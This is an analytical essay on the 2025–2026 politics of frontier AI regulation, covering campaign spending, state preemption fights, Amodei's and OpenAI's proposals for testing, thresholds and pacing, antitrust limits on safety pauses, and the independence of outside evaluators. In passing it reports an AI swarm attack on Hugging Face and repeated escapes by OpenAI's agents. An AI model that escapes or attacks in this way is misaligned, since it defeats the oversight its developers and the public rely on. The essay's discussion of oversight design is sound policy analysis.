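The dispute soon moved into election campaigns. The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules for AI, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also supported it.

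In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of the total its opponents had announced.

The two groups opposed each other in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first public target. By February 2026, its affiliates had spent about $1.1 million against him, and an affiliate of Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him. The advertisements against Bores attacked him for having worked at Palantir, citing the company's work for immigration authorities, although Lonsdale had co-founded it. Leading the Future evidently did not expect New York Democrats to reject a candidate for regulating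 AI.

The June 23 vote is a poor measure of what people think about AI laws because the race had many candidates and much of the advertising was about something else. The spending was probably also meant to show legislators elsewhere that sponsoring an AI safety law might bring a million dollars of hostile advertising.

Companies spent on opposite sides because they stood to gain from different outcomes. Light rules suit most of the start-ups Andreessen Horowitz has invested in, while Anthropic loses little from laws that require what it already does, and may gain customers from them. Brockman's donation is harder to interpret because he gave his own money and because OpenAI came to support some of the state laws that his group wanted to replace with a national policy.

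These donations fit both kinds of regulatory capture. Leading the Future could help companies avoid rules, while Public First Action could help Anthropic impose rules that it already follows. Governor JB Pritzker alleged the first kind when he signed the Illinois law, saying that many in Washington "are captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation," according to Capitol News Illinois. His charge needs evidence as much as Sacks's does, since a politician who receives a donation might have voted the same way without it.

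### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed it, although it said it preferred one national standard to many state laws.

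Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that each state's requirements can add another fixed cost. But this argument applies much better to laws about hiring software, which may affect thousands of companies, than to frontier safety laws that exempt small firms from nearly everything. A moratorium with no replacement for the state laws would also have freed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from their duties under those laws.

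President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, after Congress had again declined to include preemption in a major bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the order sought to limit those laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following summer. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burdened AI development. In July, Pritzker was still complaining that Congress had passed no comparable safety law.

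The state laws already leave some room for a national standard. In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois offers a broader exemption, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits. Illinois and California bar their cities from regulating the same subject.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

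OpenAI's position changed considerably during 2026. In February, an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which OpenAI supported. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness could have lost their claim against the company. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because it was so weak.

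By the summer OpenAI was supporting SB 315, which requires yearly audits and offers no such protection. NYU's researchers note that Illinois faced a "fierce tech lobby" against the law, but that OpenAI and Anthropic were not part of it. On September 9, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI had already stated its preference for federal rules in Altman's 2023 testimony and in its opposition to SB 1047. Its change of position on audits was more significant, since SB 1047 had also required them. SB 315 still requires less of OpenAI than SB 1047 would have, because it does not forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model.

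OpenAI may well have changed its mind about the danger. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier would give any company reason to doubt that its internal checks were enough.

OpenAI also had good strategic reasons to ask for national rules. The attack had damaged its reputation, and Congress was more likely to write a law that OpenAI could accept if the company helped to shape it. OpenAI would have to undergo audits in Illinois from 2028 anyway, so a national audit requirement would add little to its costs while binding competitors everywhere. A federal law could also replace the state laws with weaker rules. OpenAI's actions are consistent with a sincere change of mind, strategy, or both.

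The details of any audit rule would be more informative than whether it is mandatory. Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. In its original form, SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the state attorney general certify AI systems, and that certified developers receive a defense in some lawsuits. This closely resembles Ball's proposal and has the same weakness, because developers may prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors to enroll with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

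Illinois took a third approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state senate passed, bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a proper framework and followed it, so a careful audit could approve a developer with low standards.

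If Congress drafts a national law that overrides the Illinois law and requires weaker audits, OpenAI will have to decide whether to support it. Opposing it would mean giving up the chance of weaker audits, and would be much better evidence that the company has changed its mind than its September announcement.

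## The 2026 proposals to test frontier models and slow their development

The state laws mainly make developers publish safety plans and follow them. In 2026 Dario Amodei asked for much more. He wanted the federal government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market, and later a legal limit on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Either measure could delay a competitor's product, so the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against these proposals than it was against SB 53.

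### From mandatory tests to a speed limit

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed that a qualified outside body test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. If it found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas, including hacking and biological weapons, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted safeguards against favoritism by officials, and left open whether a public agency or government-approved private organizations would do the testing. In 2023 and 2024 he had thought such a law premature, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and the law might have required the wrong tests. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

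Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in the same month. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's research institute as expecting that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter on pacing the frontier, and Amodei linked to it when he adopted the phrase in September.

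In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies had to slow down because AI had been improving much faster since the summer, and because a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to make later ones safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he believed that current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could therefore greatly reduce the danger.

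His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Second, developers in democracies would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

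A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices reached the press in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes how it would work. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer and its models and have 72 hours to report a serious danger. To stop the model's release, the department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington.

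Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, set out five principles for a law. They go well beyond the draft and cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier.

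| | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, under a defined procedure |
| What they can stop | Release | Release, training and use inside the company |
| Danger required | More than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
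| Wait before a model may help improve its successors | None | About 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend |
| State safety laws | Overrides some of them | States could go further in most areas |
| Liability | Keeps state common law | Obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits |

The waiting period is the most unusual of these ideas. A company that finished a much more capable frontier model could not use it to improve the next generation until the period ended, so people would have time to study the model first. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

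The wait would matter more as AI sped up research. If a company took six months to produce each generation of models and could do nothing useful while waiting, the wait would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. If AI had cut the cycle to one month, the wait would make it three to four times as long. In practice, companies would keep working with their older models, so the effect would be smaller.

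### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

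OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, equal to a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Thresholds based on training computation similarly miss such gains. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

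The statement does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It is therefore a much smaller commitment than Amodei's, because a company can accept a limit in principle and later argue about where it lies. Antitrust law would also be an obstacle if the companies tried to agree on the thresholds among themselves.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, such as agreements to limit output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised one another to stop developing new models for six months, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

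Felstead warns that courts might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Judges might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders, but a company that guessed wrong could face years of litigation and triple damages.

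The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A contract between the companies is much riskier. Separate contracts with one shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead's central point is that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

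An official who merely brought the companies together would give them little protection from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not excuse price-fixing by oil companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidance on which safety agreements would get the more lenient treatment, but state attorneys general could still sue. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would largely remove the problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

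Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. By November, lawyers were advising companies on how to reduce the antitrust risk, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law that restricts them all. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when the companies want to hurt a rival. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a reason to ask for legislation, which companies hoping to shut out competitors would also do.

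### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* criticizes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. For the same reason, the accord could not give companies the antitrust protection of a legal order.

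Some members of Congress wanted much stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 4, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence. Casar was still promoting the bill on the day Amodei published his November essay, and argued that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

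In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a more limited bill. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that it would require companies to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down. Lieu pointed out that the Commerce Department had used an export law to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public, which he called embarrassing. The episode supports Amodei's case for a proper procedure, because officials had improvised without one.

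Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Amodei published his principles as Anthropic prepared for Democrats to take control of Congress that month. His proposals were still principles and a draft, so their effect on smaller competitors depended on details not yet written.

### What the companies gave up

David Sacks objected that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission. He was right, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down to some extent.

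For its next model, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't ready by then. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over several months, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also began a trial in which a new frontier model may not help improve its successors for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

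OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". This is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, and repeated escapes by its agents would give OpenAI a practical reason to stop. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay.

Both companies kept releasing frontier models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, when it would otherwise have started training its next model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, Anthropic then paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Customers had therefore lost very little by the end of November. The training delay would hurt Anthropic in 2027 if its next model arrived later than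 its competitors' models.

A six-week delay could be expensive. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the total is roughly $1 billion a week, or $6 billion over six weeks. Anthropic would lose much less than $6 billion, because it can still use the computers for customers and research during a delay. But the commitments give it a strong reason not to stop for long.

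Sacks also overlooks what happens when only some companies slow down. Anthropic had warned in June that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 60 to 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead. This explains why a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for a law, though one that wanted to slow its rivals would too.

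### "Trojan horse" and cartel

Vice President JD Vance called the proposals a "Trojan horse", implying that the talk of safety conceals another purpose. Anthropic's draft bill is the best place to look for that purpose, because the company did not intend the public to read the draft. It would have overridden some state safety laws and barred every federal body except the Commerce Department from ordering a developer to stop releasing a model.

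thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", that states would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and that the company would revise the text. He also explained that some members of Congress have serious doubts about passing a bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. thezvi did not consider the federal rules in the draft strong enough to justify giving up state ones.

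The draft fits the kind of capture in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. Weaker state laws would have helped Google and OpenAI as much as Anthropic, so the draft is poor evidence of a plan to burden rivals. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress offers a weak federal law that overrides the states, Anthropic's response will show how serious that change of position was.

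The charge that the companies want a cartel has a better basis in Amodei's words. He wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel offers its members much the same thing. If every company improved its models more slowly, each could spend less on training and still charge the same for its existing models.

But competitors would want the same assurance before joining an honest safety agreement, so the remark doesn't show which kind of agreement Amodei has in mind. His principles are better evidence. They don't limit how many companies may build frontier models or what they may charge, and they would let outsiders inspect the companies. If the law applied the waiting period only to models that outperformed everything already available, it might even help companies that are behind, because the leader would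 have to wait while they caught up.

The power to block models is easier to abuse. Officials could base their standards on what the largest companies already do, then block a newcomer that works differently. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, told Amodei's readers to worry about the regulator, complaining that the November essay has pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In June, Amodei had asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and the November principles call for a defined procedure. Neither text explains what would happen if the agency ignored that procedure.

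### Audits as a fixed cost

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI audits with meat inspection. Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets. When Congress extended the system in 1906, the large meatpackers persuaded it to keep paying the inspectors with taxpayers' money, while smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements.

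Evaluating AI models can be expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. If a law required every frontier developer to spend $200 million a year, the cost would be 40% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and 0.4% for one with $50 billion. A year's spending would also equal a fifth of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

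But Amodei's proposals do not require anyone to spend $200 million. Anthropic also has six evaluators from the nonprofit METR, which funds their work itself. The November principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so start-ups that adapt other companies' models would have no duties under them. The critics are right about a narrower group, the companies trying to reach the frontier. A law could protect these companies by charging evaluation fees in proportion to revenue, or by paying for evaluations with public money.

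### Liability

Critics of Amodei's September essay complained that it did not address liability. Their suspicion was reasonable, because OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from many lawsuits if they published safety documents.

Amodei responded in November. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them. This keeps the existing standard and doesn't tighten it, but it is still a real concession because companies often want protection from lawsuits in return for accepting regulation.

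Lawsuits alone would not be enough. The Common Dreams opinion article points out that liability assumes a company can pay for the damage afterwards, and that no company could pay for an existential catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. If Congress adopts his principles but adds a shield against lawsuits, the result will be much closer to what the critics feared in September.

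### The timing of the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Critics suspect that the company's warnings were part of its preparations for the listing. Scientific American notes that in June, days after confidentially filing for the listing, Anthropic called for the option of a pause, and that skeptics saw its alarming announcements as business strategy.

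The dates fit the suspicion but don't prove much. A listing takes months to prepare, and Anthropic published something about AI risk in most of those months. It also called for transparency laws long before it filed. The draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies must disclose serious risks to investors and can be sued for leaving them out.

The market's reaction to the November essay is hard to interpret too. Anthropic's shares reportedly rose by between 5% and 9% that day. Investors may have liked the safety plans, but Mynavi News reports that they were also struck by a passage about Anthropic using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Shareholders normally see a delay to a company's next model as bad news, so the message would have been a risky way for Anthropic to try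 to please them.

OpenAI was more open about taking advantage of the timing. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, ended the company's September call for mandatory national rules with a section titled "Use the window". Malone News presents this as part of a suspicious sequence of events that month. Lehane clearly saw a political opportunity, but people who sincerely want a law also wait for a time when it might pass.

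### How independent are the evaluators?

Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' relatives and friends control the organizations that would evaluate frontier models. METR has received most of the criticism because in September Amodei named it as a possible evaluator.

The claim is wrong about direct payments. METR states that donors fund it, that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models. This access saves METR money, and the companies could withdraw it.

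Money from Anthropic shares might still reach METR indirectly. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved shares in Anthropic to a charitable foundation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Moskovitz's philanthropic organizations support METR. One of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. Protos did not verify Bass's account. METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, but the list is incomplete.

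If Bass is right, some of METR's donors would profit from Anthropic's success. The foundation's stake could have been worth over $7 billion in May 2026. That conflict would be worth disclosing, but Bass would also have to show that a donor influenced METR's findings or that METR softened them to keep a donor.

The evidence for personal ties is much better because it comes from METR itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR employees could not evaluate Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's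 sister. Experts with no connections to the companies would be hard to find in such a small field.

Accenture is not part of this social circle, but Anthropic pays it directly. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators who have no other significant business with frontier developers and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition because it had announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to its business customers. The evaluation contract is worth about $200 million a year, a tiny part of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, but the unit that does the work may depend on it much more. Anthropic accepts that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long run.

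An evaluator also needs enough access and the freedom to publish what it finds. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model designs. Anthropic may remove narrowly defined details from their reports but cannot veto their conclusions, and METR may publicly object to a removal. Other evaluators face tighter limits. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

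These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. thezvi still thinks the companies have not delivered the employee-like access they promised.

Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Banks cannot dismiss the government supervisors whom Amodei used as his precedent. A law requiring embedded evaluators would stop a company from removing them all, but it could still let the company pick the most lenient ones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organizations. A public agency could assign evaluators from a larger pool and pay them itself, though it would have to recruit from the same small community or train new people.
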